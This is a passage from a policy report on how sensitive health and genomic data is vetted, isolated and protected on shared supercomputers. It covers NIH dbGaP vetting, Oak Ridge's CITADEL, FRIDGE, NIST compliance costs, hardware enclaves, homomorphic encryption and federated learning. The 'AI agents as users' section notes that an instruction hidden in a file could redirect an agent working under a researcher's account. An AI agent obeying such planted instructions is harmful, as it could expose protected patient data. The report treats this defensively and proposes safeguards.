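There is little evidence on how well this vetting works. NAIRR tells applicants to expect a decision within three months, followed by one to three weeks to get started on the machine. ALCF aims to decide by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th. Start-up requests, for projects of up to three months on a single resource, should take two weeks. These are all targets, and neither source reports how long applicants actually waited or how many NAIRR turned down.

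For dbGaP, NIH estimates that a researcher spends 45 minutes on an initial request and the signing official 30 minutes. These figures are based on simulations and cover only the paperwork. NIH's filing does not report how long the committees take or how often they refuse. NIH's estimate of the total paperwork fell from 158,776 hours a year to 9,783. NIH attributes this to fewer applicants, each making about four requests instead of ten, but does not explain why demand fell. The new restrictions may have put people off, or the earlier estimate may have been too high.

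The record on breaches is better, but old. By 1 July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. The page still gave those figures in August 2026. Some of the violations had little to do with vetting, such as mistakes by the scientists who supplied the data, software errors that could have let outsiders in, and users publishing before an agreed date. In others, approved users had used data inappropriately.

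Data is hard to recall once users have copies. In one of the supplier's mistakes, a dataset included someone who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users had already downloaded it. NIH had all 49 destroy their copies and every analysis based on the data, according to its *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). If they had all been working in one enclave, its operator could have removed the person's record in one place, though the users would still have had to redo their analyses.

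The 0.1% figure probably understates misuse. NIH relies heavily on users and institutions to report violations, and someone who secretly copies a file is unlikely to report it. The rate would also be higher per researcher than per request, because most researchers make several requests. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA 2022) urged NIH to adopt a strong audit policy with "stringent civil and criminal penalties". NIH's standard agreement lets the agency cut off access, investigate and seek a court order. Britain's Digital Economy Act goes further by making unlawful disclosure of personal information a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

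### Relying on the home institution

Much of the checking falls to the project leader, who has the strongest interest in getting the work started. NIH's committee never meets the geneticist. It relies on the signing official, who may know her only as a name on a staff list and relies on her to describe her team accurately. Oak Ridge also relies on her to approve her team's accounts. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, a national scheme for sharing time on many university supercomputers, would also require her to make sure that none of her users was under a federal research security ban.

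Universities also vary in how well they can do their share of the vetting. NIH's Falvella said that until recently most research institutions had not had to follow specific security standards. In *Working with NIH Controlled-Access Data*, Stony Brook University asks researchers to consult its research security office before they add someone to a project, move the data or change institutions. This is good advice, but it relies on researchers remembering to contact the office.

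Even careful vetting establishes only who someone is, where they work and what they say they plan to do. It is good at stopping impostors and unsuitable projects, but it did not stop people using borrowed logins at UK Biobank. Yearly renewal helps a little, but it relies mostly on the same people reporting on themselves.

### AI agents as users

Vetting becomes harder when the user is an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a series of steps, such as opening files, writing code, running it and correcting errors. The geneticist might reasonably want an agent, running under her account, to build her model.

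The rules are written for human users. NIH's guidebook defines the requester, the signing official and the lead developer, but not an AI agent. Argonne's May 2026 user agreement forbids group accounts and the sharing of accounts or login tokens (ALCF, 2026). It is unclear whether running an agent counts as sharing. A computing centre could treat the agent as a tool, like any other script, and hold the geneticist responsible for what it does, or it could decide that she has shared her account with something the centre never approved.

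Under NIH's terms, an agent whose model runs inside the enclave looks like ordinary software, because the data stays with the approved team. If the agent instead sends file contents to an AI company's servers, the geneticist may be giving the data to an organisation not included in her request. NIH allows outside computing services that meet its security standard, so the company might qualify, but she would need to settle that before using the agent. She would also have to comply with separate NIH restrictions, noted by the University of Pittsburgh, on using the data for generative AI models.

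The usual checks do not work well for software agents. An agent has no employer to vouch for it, and suspending its access does little to deter it. It can also take thousands of actions before the geneticist looks at any of them, and a malicious instruction hidden in a file could redirect it. NIH learns almost nothing about these risks when it approves her.

A separate account for each agent would be a sensible start. The geneticist would remain responsible for it, but the enclave could give it access to fewer files than she has and shut it down without locking her out. The developers who build and maintain NIH's repositories do not fit the usual request either, so NIH has a separate procedure for them. Their leaders describe the work in a "Developer Use Statement", a dedicated committee reviews it, and approval must be renewed every two years. A similar statement for an agent could name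 the model, where it runs, which files it may open and who is supervising it.

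## Isolating sensitive work on a shared supercomputer

Vetting determines who gets an account on a supercomputer, but the computing centre must still keep each project's data from users outside the project. A small enclave can do this with its own servers in a locked room. But few projects could justify a whole supercomputer, so sensitive work usually has to share one with ordinary research.

### Why a supercomputer is hard to close off

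A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, or nodes, on a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), NIST guide SP 800-223, divides such a machine into four zones. Users log in and move files through the access zone, run programs in the computing zone and keep their data in the storage zone. Administrators control all of it from the management zone.

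Thousands of people may share these zones. They log in to the same few nodes to write and test their programs. A scheduler queues their jobs and sends each one to whichever nodes are free, so a program that reads hospital records might start on a node that has just finished running another user's climate model. The nodes also share a file system, because a job running on a thousand of them needs every node to have access to the same data.

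The shared file system is probably the most serious weakness. On most supercomputers, each node's operating system enforces file permissions, so a rogue machine that connects to the storage can ignore them and take complete control of the data. Guo and colleagues warn that such a machine could also forge traffic on the fast network and perhaps gain privileges in other zones.

Supercomputing centres also prioritise speed and commonly do without virtual machines, so less separates a user's program from the node's operating system than on a commercial cloud. *Secure HPC*, a paper proposing a workflow for sensitive data on such machines, argues that ordinary file permissions are not enough protection because new vulnerabilities keep being discovered.

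A computing centre cannot always repair a vulnerability at once. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025), Oak Ridge's yearly account of its supercomputers, explains that staff and users may have to rebuild their scientific software after an emergency patch and check that it still gives correct results. In 2020 a series of break-ins forced European supercomputers offline during COVID-19 research, according to an HPCwire article cited in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024).

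### How CITADEL closes off part of the machine

Oak Ridge National Laboratory isolates sensitive work on its shared supercomputers with CITADEL, a framework it announced in 2021 and offered to NAIRR Secure on Summit. CITADEL now runs on Frontier, a newer supercomputer.

CITADEL was built partly so that researchers could use Summit to process doctors' notes. Software can strip names and addresses from the fixed fields of a medical record, but Jeremy Cohen, a programme manager at the laboratory, told OLCF that no tool could reliably remove them from free text. The notes therefore had to stay in a protected environment, which Summit did not have before CITADEL.

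Suppose NAIRR sends the researcher with the hospital records to Oak Ridge. An export control officer reviews her project and puts it in the strictest of three categories because it uses protected health information. Before the project can start, the researcher has to join a call with a security officer about the risks and restrictions.

**Entry.** The researcher logs in with her project username, a PIN and a code from a small electronic token, and must connect from an internet address the laboratory has approved. A thief abroad who had her PIN and token would still need to get onto her university's network. A colleague who borrowed them would already be on that network, so the address check would do little to prevent the kind of account sharing that UK Biobank discovered.

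**Separate login nodes.** CITADEL has its own login nodes, with the same hardware and software as Frontier's ordinary ones, so a program built for one side will run on the other. However, CITADEL's login nodes cannot reach the internet, and many researchers are used to downloading software libraries as they build a program. For those who cannot change how they work, OLCF may provide a partner project on the ordinary side of Frontier. Researchers can write to the project's folder from the ordinary side but can only read it from inside CITADEL, so they can use it to bring code in but not to take records out.

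Researchers working inside CITADEL see only one file system, Arx, which users on the ordinary side of the supercomputer can't see. Arx also has to keep protected projects apart. The laboratory promises, for example, that a Veterans Affairs project and a project for Medicare's administrators will never be able to read each other's patient records.

The researcher submits her job to a special queue, which temporarily takes nodes from the main machine. Each node restarts with a version of its operating system that connects only to Arx and restricts network connections. The job then runs at Frontier's full speed.

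**Clean-up.** When the job finishes, the nodes restart again, which wipes any leftover data from their memory, and return to ordinary use.

Because of these restarts, Oak Ridge can use any of Frontier's 9,856 nodes for protected work. The alternative, a small machine reserved for sensitive data, would sit idle when nobody needed it and could not run the largest jobs. The restarts briefly delay the start of each job. This hardly matters for a training run lasting a day, but it could irritate someone who is debugging a program and wants to run it twenty times in an afternoon.

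**Encryption.** The current version of the file system, Arx2, encrypts data from end to end and uses a key manager outside the storage system. The disks are in locked cabinets, and someone who stole them would presumably be unable to read the data. This does not hide the records from the laboratory, because programs have to work on decrypted data and administrators control the nodes where they run. Hardware enclaves are meant to protect data from administrators while a program is using it.

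**Moving data.** The hospital's records enter through dedicated transfer nodes, which nobody can log in to directly. Researchers move data in and out through these nodes with Globus, a service for transferring large research files. In 2023 OLCF offered no long-term storage for protected projects, so teams had to plan where their data would go when the project ended.

Arx held 3 petabytes in 2023. Oak Ridge installed Arx2, with 18 petabytes, in December 2024. In August 2025, engineers added a cabinet salvaged from Summit's old storage, which brought Arx2 to 32 petabytes and made reading and writing 50% faster, according to OLCF.

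Before approving CITADEL, the laboratory had a "red team" of security professionals test it, and a third party accredited the framework. In 2024 Oak Ridge's security team dealt with 21 threats more serious than routine scans and probes, and Abraham and colleagues report that none led to a compromise. That is a good record, but it covers all of the facility's systems, not just CITADEL, and includes only the threats the team noticed. The facility's formal authorization was also only interim at the time, because the federal official responsible had retired and his successor was still reviewing the policies.

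### A million veterans' records

CITADEL's main user has been the Million Veteran Program, in which Veterans Affairs collects genetic and health data from volunteers. In 2022 a joint team used CITADEL to build a network of correlations among millions of items from veterans' health records. The records were stored in a separate protected system at Oak Ridge. Ioana Danciu, who led the project, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that her team opened a secure tunnel from that system to Summit, ran the computation and transferred the data back.

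The largest result came from a genome-wide association study, which tests whether people with a given genetic variant are more likely to have a given trait, such as high cholesterol. The team tested about 44 million variants against 2,068 traits, using data on 635,969 veterans. This required more than 350 billion tests and more than 500,000 node-hours (one node running for one hour) on Summit. The team found 26,049 associations across 1,270 health traits, according to OLCF's *'Crown jewel' study sets new standard for genomic analysis*.

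The size of the study mattered because earlier research had relied heavily on people of European descent. *Diversity and scale* (Verma et al., 2024) reports that 29% of participants in the Million Veteran Program are genetically closest to African, East Asian or mixed American populations. Of the 13,672 regions of the genome that the study linked to a trait, 1,608 reached statistical significance only when the team included participants outside the European group. A smaller protected machine might have forced the researchers to approximate. Ravi Madduri, the senior author, said that they would have had to sacrifice accuracy on ordinary processors.

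OLCF's account of the study does not mention CITADEL by name, but its later article on Arx2 lists the veterans' genome work among the projects that depend on these protections. The study is therefore fairly convincing evidence that a shared supercomputer can handle very sensitive data at full scale. It is weaker evidence that others could easily do the same, because the raw data had been prepared for a different kind of processor and took years to convert. The 30 terabytes of raw data would fill only about a thousandth of Arx2, so storage was not the obstacle.

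After the 2025 expansion, Oak Ridge was hosting only two efforts with protected patient data on Frontier: the veterans' programme and its work with the National Cancer Institute on models that classify pathology reports. Both partners are federal agencies with long-standing ties to the laboratory. A university hospital bringing its own records would be a newer kind of user.

### Triton and FRIDGE

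The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which now leads the NAIRR Operations Center, took a different approach with its campus cluster, the Triton Shared Computing Cluster. In June 2026 it announced a secure environment on Triton that met NIST SP 800-171 and could hold NIH's controlled-access data. *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026) reports that staff reviewed the security plan, controls and data handling across the whole cluster.

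Researchers can pay for time on Triton as they use it (the centre's "hotel" model) or buy their own nodes in the cluster (the "condo" model). Both options are available in the secure environment. This would be convenient for the geneticist, who could keep using a cluster whose staff she knows, but she would still need a campus security office to attest to NIH that the environment met the standard.

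Triton and CITADEL are hard to compare on security because Oak Ridge has published how CITADEL separates protected jobs from ordinary ones, while San Diego's announcement concerns Triton's compliance with a standard. A centre can comply in several ways, so a cautious data owner would ask San Diego about shared storage and what happens to a node between jobs.

British researchers are trying to let an existing enclave borrow part of a supercomputer. FRIDGE, a project involving the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, is designed for Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which belong to Britain's counterpart to NAIRR. It works in three steps, as O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, describes:

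1. The supercomputer's host cuts off a group of nodes from the internet and the rest of the machine, and hands control of them to the organisation that runs the enclave.
2. The organisation sets up the nodes as a satellite of its enclave, under its own rules.
3. It opens a secure tunnel between the two parts, which can then communicate only with each other.

FRIDGE differs from CITADEL mainly in who is in charge. A hospital that sends records to Oak Ridge has to trust Oak Ridge's rules and staff. With FRIDGE, the hospital can keep working with an enclave it has already approved, whose managers still decide who gets access and what may leave. This would be useful in the United States, where a researcher has to persuade her hospital to trust each NAIRR provider separately.

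FRIDGE is less mature than CITADEL. The team planned to deploy it on Dawn and then validate it on Isambard-AI, according to DARE UK's *FRIDGE*. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes a follow-on project that will link enclaves at the Turing Institute and King's College London to both machines for studies of heart scans, breast cancer samples and brain scans. The datasets include UK Biobank and a collection of 170,000 brain scans from 40,000 patients.

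In February 2026, O'Reilly said the team still had some large problems to solve. It needed a way to keep one shared, up-to-date copy of each dataset and to fit secure projects into the government's process for awarding computing time. It also needed an option for researchers who have no enclave to extend, and a way to grow from a few projects to hundreds.

The hosting agreement forbids the supercomputer's owner from looking inside the satellite, but the owner still has the technical means to do so, and more engineering of the same kind will not change that. O'Reilly accepts that this may not be good enough for highly sensitive data. A successor project, TRUSTEE, is testing whether hardware enclaves could lock the owner out.

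The Dutch computing centre SURF and its partners took an intermediate approach, using virtual machines to create private clusters inside an ordinary supercomputer. Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues (2021) reported little loss of speed in *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems*. The method does not require changes to the existing machine, so it may appeal to centres that cannot afford to build a system like CITADEL.

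### The NIH rule of January 2025

NIH's notice NOT-OD-24-157, which took effect on 25 January 2025, gave American universities a strong reason to build secure environments. It made SP 800-171 the standard for anyone holding controlled-access genomes. Researchers with an existing agreement did not have to comply until they next renewed it. Researchers outside the United States who cannot meet SP 800-171 may use the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead.

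NIH refused universities' request for more time but softened the rule, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), a guide from an association of research universities. An institution may fall short on some controls if it has done its best to implement them and has a "plan of action and milestones" for reducing the remaining risk. The wording that applicants must accept in ABCD Study's *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), from a large study of adolescent brain development, also states that institutions with such plans "will be considered compliant".

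The geneticist can therefore truthfully attest to compliance while her university's cluster still lacks some of the safeguards. According to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025), the attestation covers only the systems that hold the data and is based on the university's own assessment. NIH was also not planning to actively audit compliance, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*.

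The rule therefore depends heavily on honest and competent self-assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. NIH (2025) cited that recommendation when it proposed requiring controlled access for many more kinds of human data, including protein measurements, personal health data and images of the face or head. Repositories for these data would need security equivalent to SP 800-171. NIH expects demand for controlled storage to grow, so weaknesses in the present system would affect many more people.

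### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

SP 800-171 applies to everything from office file servers to supercomputers, and some of its controls, such as rapid patching, fit supercomputers badly. SP 800-223 describes the problems of these machines, but NIST intended it as a conceptual guide, not a checklist.

NIST followed it in May 2026 with the more practical SP 800-234, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026). It is an "overlay", which adapts an existing set of controls to one kind of system. It starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a selection from the SP 800-53 catalogue, and adds guidance to 60 of those controls so that administrators can apply them without severely reducing the machine's performance. Its contributors include people who run supercomputers at national laboratories, NASA and universities.

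The overlay should help a centre decide what a control means for a login node or a shared file system. But NIH's rule specifies SP 800-171, so adopting the overlay does not by itself make a university compliant. The university could still use the overlay to explain its choices, since NIST derived SP 800-171 from the same catalogue that the overlay uses.

### What compliance costs

The best collection of cost figures comes from CASC, whose members have to pay these costs. Its 2025 paper takes preparation costs from a COGR survey and assessment costs from federal estimates for a cybersecurity certification programme.

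| Cost | Smaller institution or centre | Larger institution or centre |
|---|---|---|
| IT | $12,500 | about $147,000 |
| Preparation and training | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Self-assessment (three years) | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Outside assessment (three years) | $104,670 | $117,768 |

In the survey, a smaller institution is one that spends less than $100 million a year on research. Assessment is hardest for small centres to afford, because outside assessors charge them nearly as much as they charge large ones. None of the figures in the table includes new supercomputing hardware or software, which would be the biggest expense. CASC thinks that a fully isolated system, with its own storage, network and staff, could cost millions of dollars a year.

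CASC says no single person or unit in most organisations can manage all the controls. Security staff, lawyers, research administrators and the computing centre have to agree on who does what, and they often use different terms for the same things. Someone then has to keep the documents up to date and review the controls for as long as the university holds the data. CASC warns against paying for this with a one-time grant. Whether researchers can charge compliance costs directly to an NIH award depends on the award.

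A new system on campus takes at least a year to plan, buy, secure and open. NIH published its notice six months before the rule took effect, so a university starting from nothing had little chance of building one in time. Pennsylvania planned to open a cloud environment in February 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, and to have its new computing centre ready later that year.

Commercial clouds are quicker because the provider has already put some of the controls in place, but they are expensive for heavy computing. CASC cites estimates that a cloud costs three to eight times as much as a university's own supercomputer, although its reference dates from 2020 and prices may have changed. The gap matters much less to a laboratory that runs a few small analyses a year than to one that trains large models.

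More than half of CASC's members have taken a cheaper approach by upgrading an environment they already had for HIPAA records. This is sensible where such an environment exists, but a university without a medical school may not have one.

There is a good case for the standard, despite the trouble it causes. NIH's previous guidance was much weaker, and a common list of controls gives universities and data owners specific requirements to discuss. The standard also gets data out of badly protected places, which may be its greatest benefit. Under WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security*, laboratories that keep NIH's data on their own servers must move it to a certified facility when they renew their agreements. A server under a desk is a much easier target than a professionally run cluster.

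One objection to the present arrangement is that a centre serving both a geneticist and a defence engineer may have to document much the same safeguards twice. NIH points to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 but accepts Revision 2, while the Defense Department requires Revision 2 and is introducing outside audits for sensitive contracts. HIPAA and the arms regulations add further requirements. CASC wants federal agencies to agree on one system, and the present arrangement has no obvious benefit.

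A more serious objection is that the rule makes universities spend money without giving NIH much assurance. A centre with an honest list of unfinished work can make the same declaration as one with every control in place. Outside assessments would help distinguish them, but would add nearly $70,000 to each institution's costs over three years.

Universities would do better to share a few well-tested enclaves than to each build their own. Some already subscribe to another institution's protected system, and the NAIRR Task Force's specialised provider would have offered something similar nationally. With fewer enclaves to check, NIH could inspect each one properly, and the geneticist's university would have to secure little more than the laptops its researchers use to log in.

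## Computing on data that nobody may see

CITADEL and FRIDGE keep other users of a supercomputer away from a hospital's records, but the people who run the machine could still read them. Hardware enclaves and homomorphic encryption largely prevent this by hiding the records from the operator even while a program works on them. Federated learning and synthetic data instead help when several hospitals hold records that would be more useful together, but none will hand over its own.

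### Hardware enclaves and attestation

A hardware enclave works by encrypting the memory that a program uses, with keys that the operator never has.

Suppose the hospital researcher wants to train her readmissions model on a cloud company's machine, and her hospital does not trust the company. She supplies a program, the hospital supplies encrypted records, and the work goes like this:

1. The processor loads the program into a protected region of memory.
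2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that would change if anyone altered the code. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.
4. If they match, the hospital sends the key to its records over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected region.
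5. The program decrypts the records there, trains the model and encrypts it before sending it out.

The hospital receives a model that it can open but the cloud company cannot. The company's administrators could still stop the job, but could not read the records or secretly change the program.

Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. As Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, NVIDIA's recent GPUs can start in a confidential mode. The system then encrypts all traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs themselves.

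The hospital still has to trust whatever software runs inside the protected region, and how much software that is depends on the design. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs from Intel. SGX protects a single program, so the hospital has little else to trust, but complicated software is hard to run on it. TDX, which Asad and Grunseid used for their GPU tests, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. It is much easier to use, but a flaw anywhere in that operating system could expose the data.

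### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The protection slowed language models' text generation by only 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, but by 30% to 40% with standard software.

The difference arises because the system encrypts each instruction the main processor sends to the GPUs, which adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. The GPUs calculate as fast as before. The two researchers wrote a small test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of producing text. With the protection on, a step took 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one, the slowdown fell to 4%.

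The loss is greater for short answers than for long ones because a model running on several GPUs exchanges much more data between them while processing a question than while generating the answer. In one set of runs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if the slowdown looks small. But Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found losses of only 4% to 8% on the older H100 GPU. These losses shrank as the model was given more work at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. An earlier study, summarised in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), also found that transfers between processor and GPU were an important source of the delay. The low figures for running a finished model are therefore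 fairly reliable.

Training slows down more because the GPUs have to combine their results after every step. On eight B200s, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, a slowdown of 13%. For a second model, the slowdown was 11%. At these rates, a ten-day training run would take a little over eleven days. With a more compact number format that normally speeds up training, the slowdown rose to 24%.

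Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) had found much larger losses a year earlier in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They studied a common method in which each GPU trains on different examples, then the GPUs average their corrections by passing them around a ring. With *n* GPUs and *k* such exchanges per training step, this requires 4*k*(*n* − 1) encryption and decryption operations. For GPT-2 XL, a fairly small language model by today's standards, *k* was 142, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. Each step took almost 42 times as long as it did without protection. Combining the exchanges into fewer, larger ones reduced this to about three times as long.

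The B200 figures are a better guide to current machines. Lee and colleagues had to emulate the protection because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption software and could check it against real hardware only for a single GPU. Their formula still explains why the overhead grows with the number of GPUs and why fewer, larger exchanges reduce it.

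Neither team measured training across several machines, which is the main reason to use a supercomputer. With the protection on, a B200 cannot exchange data directly with the network card, so the data has to go through the main processor, which is slower. An emerging hardware standard would let the network card join the protected region, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. The cost of training across machines is still unmeasured, so a job on a thousand nodes could lose more than 13%.

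### What a hardware enclave can still give away

An operator who can't read encrypted records may still learn something from which ones a program opens, and when, as Cerf (2026) explains in *Protecting cloud data the moment encryption stops*. For example, if a program for cancer patients opens one person's record every three weeks, an observer might guess that the person is having chemotherapy. Researchers are working on "oblivious computation", which processes data so that the access pattern reveals nothing.

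Lee and colleagues note that NVIDIA's design does not cover leaks of this kind, which occur through side channels, meaning indirect clues such as timing. NVIDIA does disable precise timing and profiling tools on the GPU in confidential mode, which removes some of these clues but makes slow programs harder to diagnose. Someone with physical access to a server can also defeat some hardware enclaves, so the server must still be kept in a locked room and run by staff the hospital has reason to trust.

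Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. An approved program with a mistake in it could still write patients' names into its results, so the hospital has to read the code before it approves the fingerprint, and someone still has to check the output. The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because everything else depends on the manufacturer's signature. For most hospitals, this is probably better than trusting the administrator of a particular machine, who is closer to their patients' data than a large chipmaker is.

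### De-identifying doctors' notes with OpenMined

A NAIRR project that uses hardware enclaves could reduce the need for secure enclaves. According to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, the non-profit has received approval to start work with a professor at Indiana University on a tool that removes identifying details from medical text. Oak Ridge built CITADEL partly because no tool could do this reliably. If the new tool worked, hospitals could share many notes that now have to stay in secure enclaves.

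The team plans to put a small language model inside a hardware enclave, where it would read the original notes and produce versions without names, addresses and other identifiers. The team would make the model by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A small model would be cheaper to run on millions of notes. OpenMined has reported only the approval so far, and hopes to publish a case study.

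Distillation may also protect privacy, but the evidence is thin. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* describes an attack that tried to identify which patients' notes a model had learned from. The attack scored 0.71 against a teacher model and 0.55 against its student, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. However, the researchers had deliberately made the teacher memorise its data, and the student learned nothing from it. The student gave much the same answer to every note, so it had little information to leak.

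Removing the names may not be enough either. *De-identification is not enough* reports that a similar attack succeeded against a model trained on de-identified notes. The attacker must already have a copy of the person's note, which limits the danger. But the Indiana team still has a reason to test any model later trained on its cleaned notes, as well as count the names the tool misses.

OpenMined has finished one NAIRR project, with Concordia University Wisconsin. The project used records from more than one institution to study why students stay or drop out, without breaching the federal law on student privacy. OpenMined says the project is now a reference for other NAIRR work, but its summary gives no figures for accuracy or privacy.

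### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital does not have to trust a chip either. It encrypts its numbers and sends them to a computer, which does arithmetic on them without decrypting them and returns an encrypted answer. Only the hospital has the key to decrypt the answer.

A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose two wards had 12 and 30 readmissions, and the hospital wants an outside computer to add them up. It hides each figure by adding a secret number:

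- 12 + 507 = 519
- 30 + 291 = 321

The computer receives 519 and 321 and returns their sum, 840. The hospital subtracts its two secret numbers, which total 798, and gets 42, the sum of its original figures. The computer has done the addition without receiving either original figure.

This trick works only for addition. Real schemes use much harder mathematics so that the computer can multiply as well. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so it can in principle run entirely on encrypted data. Programmers usually have to approximate its other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

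Homomorphic encryption is too slow for large language models. Chrapek and colleagues write that it can make a calculation up to 10,000 times slower, and that even simple image recognition takes minutes. At 10,000 times slower, a one-day training run would take 27 years. They quote the 10,000 figure from earlier work, but New York University's Tandon School of Engineering also describes this kind of computing as "thousands of times too slow for everyday use".

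NYU Tandon is leading one attempt to speed up encrypted computing, with Stanford and the City University of New York. With funding from a $3.8 million National Science Foundation grant, the group is building an open platform on which researchers can design and share faster chips for this work. Specialised chips could help a great deal, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with a hardware enclave, which slows computation by a few per cent.

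Chrapek and colleagues also object that homomorphic encryption does not protect the result from tampering. In the toy example, a compromised computer could return 900, and the hospital would subtract 798 and believe it had 102 readmissions. The hospital could mix in some sums whose answers it already knows, which would expose careless or repeated tampering but might miss a single false answer. A hardware enclave guards against tampering better because attestation shows the hospital which program produced the result.

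### Federated learning

Sometimes the hospitals won't let their records leave the building, even encrypted. Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the records. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and sends back either the new model weights or only the changes to them, called an update. The coordinator averages what it receives into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

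The usual method, federated averaging, gives each hospital influence in proportion to its number of patients. For three hospitals with *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ patients, the new value of each weight is:

*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Suppose that one weight in the readmissions model starts at 0.50 and the hospitals have 10,000 patients between them.

| Hospital | Patients | Share of patients | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
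|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| **New shared weight** | | | | **0.59** |

A plain average would have given 0.70, because the smallest hospital would have counted as much as the largest. If every hospital took one training step on all its patients before averaging, the weighted result would be the same as training on the pooled records. In practice, hospitals usually take many steps between averages, which reduces communication but lets their models diverge. If Hospital C is the only one with many rural patients, the shared model may also work badly for them, because Hospital C has only a tenth of the total weight.

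Federated learning removes the need to pool records, but the model updates can still reveal information about those records. If the weight in the table reflects how strongly a rare diagnosis predicts readmission, the jump at Hospital C suggests that the hospital treated patients with that diagnosis.

One defense is to encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only their total. Homomorphic encryption is practical here because it mostly has to add numbers rather than run a whole neural network. According to OpenMined, Grambling State University presented a project that combines the two methods at the NAIRR pilot's first annual meeting. The hospitals could still learn about each other, though. A and B could subtract their own contributions from the shared result to work out what C sent. Adding random noise to the updates, a technique called differential privacy, gives some protection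 against this but makes the model less accurate.

Oak Ridge has applied federated learning to cancer records. Hanson's March 2024 talk, *Disease detection at the speed of life*, described a system linking cancer registries in Utah, Seattle, New Jersey, New Mexico, Louisiana and Kentucky, with CITADEL as part of the design. The registries don't have to pool their reports, but they do have to trust a central participant, which the talk calls a "trusted host". Hanson's slides show a choice between high privacy and high accuracy but give no figure for the accuracy the registries would lose. Her laboratory had earlier planned to simulate attacks on such a system and look for leaks, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Cancer research inspires improved training models for natural language processing*.

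### PARAPET

The largest new public project in this area, the Prototype Architecture for Research Advances using Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PARAPET), combines several of these methods. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded San Diego State University, Arizona State University and the University of Utah $5 million over five years for the project. Quintana (2026), in *NSF awards $5M across three institutions to enhance data protection*, describes it as a national service on which researchers could share private data and compute on it.

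The team plans to let one user send encrypted data that another can work on without decrypting it. It also plans to let institutions train models locally and send only the updates, which PARAPET would average into a larger model. Joann Chen, a computer scientist at San Diego State, said the long-term aim is that an attacker who copied the encrypted data "can't do much about it".

These are all plans, and the award is too recent for results. It is also small for a national service, at $1 million a year shared by three universities. The first useful evidence may come from Utah, where the ophthalmologist Adam Dubis will use PARAPET to look for ways to diagnose and treat rare eye diseases, according to Quintana's *The U joins two other universities on $5M NSF grant*. This would be a good test because a single hospital rarely has enough patients with a rare disease to train a model.

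A smaller project at Boston University, called OPAL, has $1.2 million over three years from the same foundation. According to Boston University's *$1.2M NSF Award for Privacy-Preserving Cloud Analytics Testbed* (2026), OPAL will combine hardware enclaves with multiparty computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Chrapek and colleagues think multiparty computation has much the same practical problems as homomorphic encryption. Combining it with enclaves is therefore sensible, because the team could use multiparty computation, which is slow, only for small calculations and run the large ones in the enclaves.

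### Synthetic data and Oak Ridge's cancer reports

Synthetic data goes further and replaces the real records. A team trains a generative model on real records, then uses it to produce invented ones with similar patterns. If the method works, other researchers can download the invented records and use them on any machine, without an enclave.

The synthetic pathology reports from the Oak Ridge project that used NAIRR Secure are meant to help train the software that cancer registries use to code new cases. National cancer statistics run about two years behind, partly because people have to read the reports and enter the codes. By March 2024, according to Hanson, the registries' software was coding 23% to 27% of reports by itself, with more than 98% accuracy, and leaving the rest uncoded.

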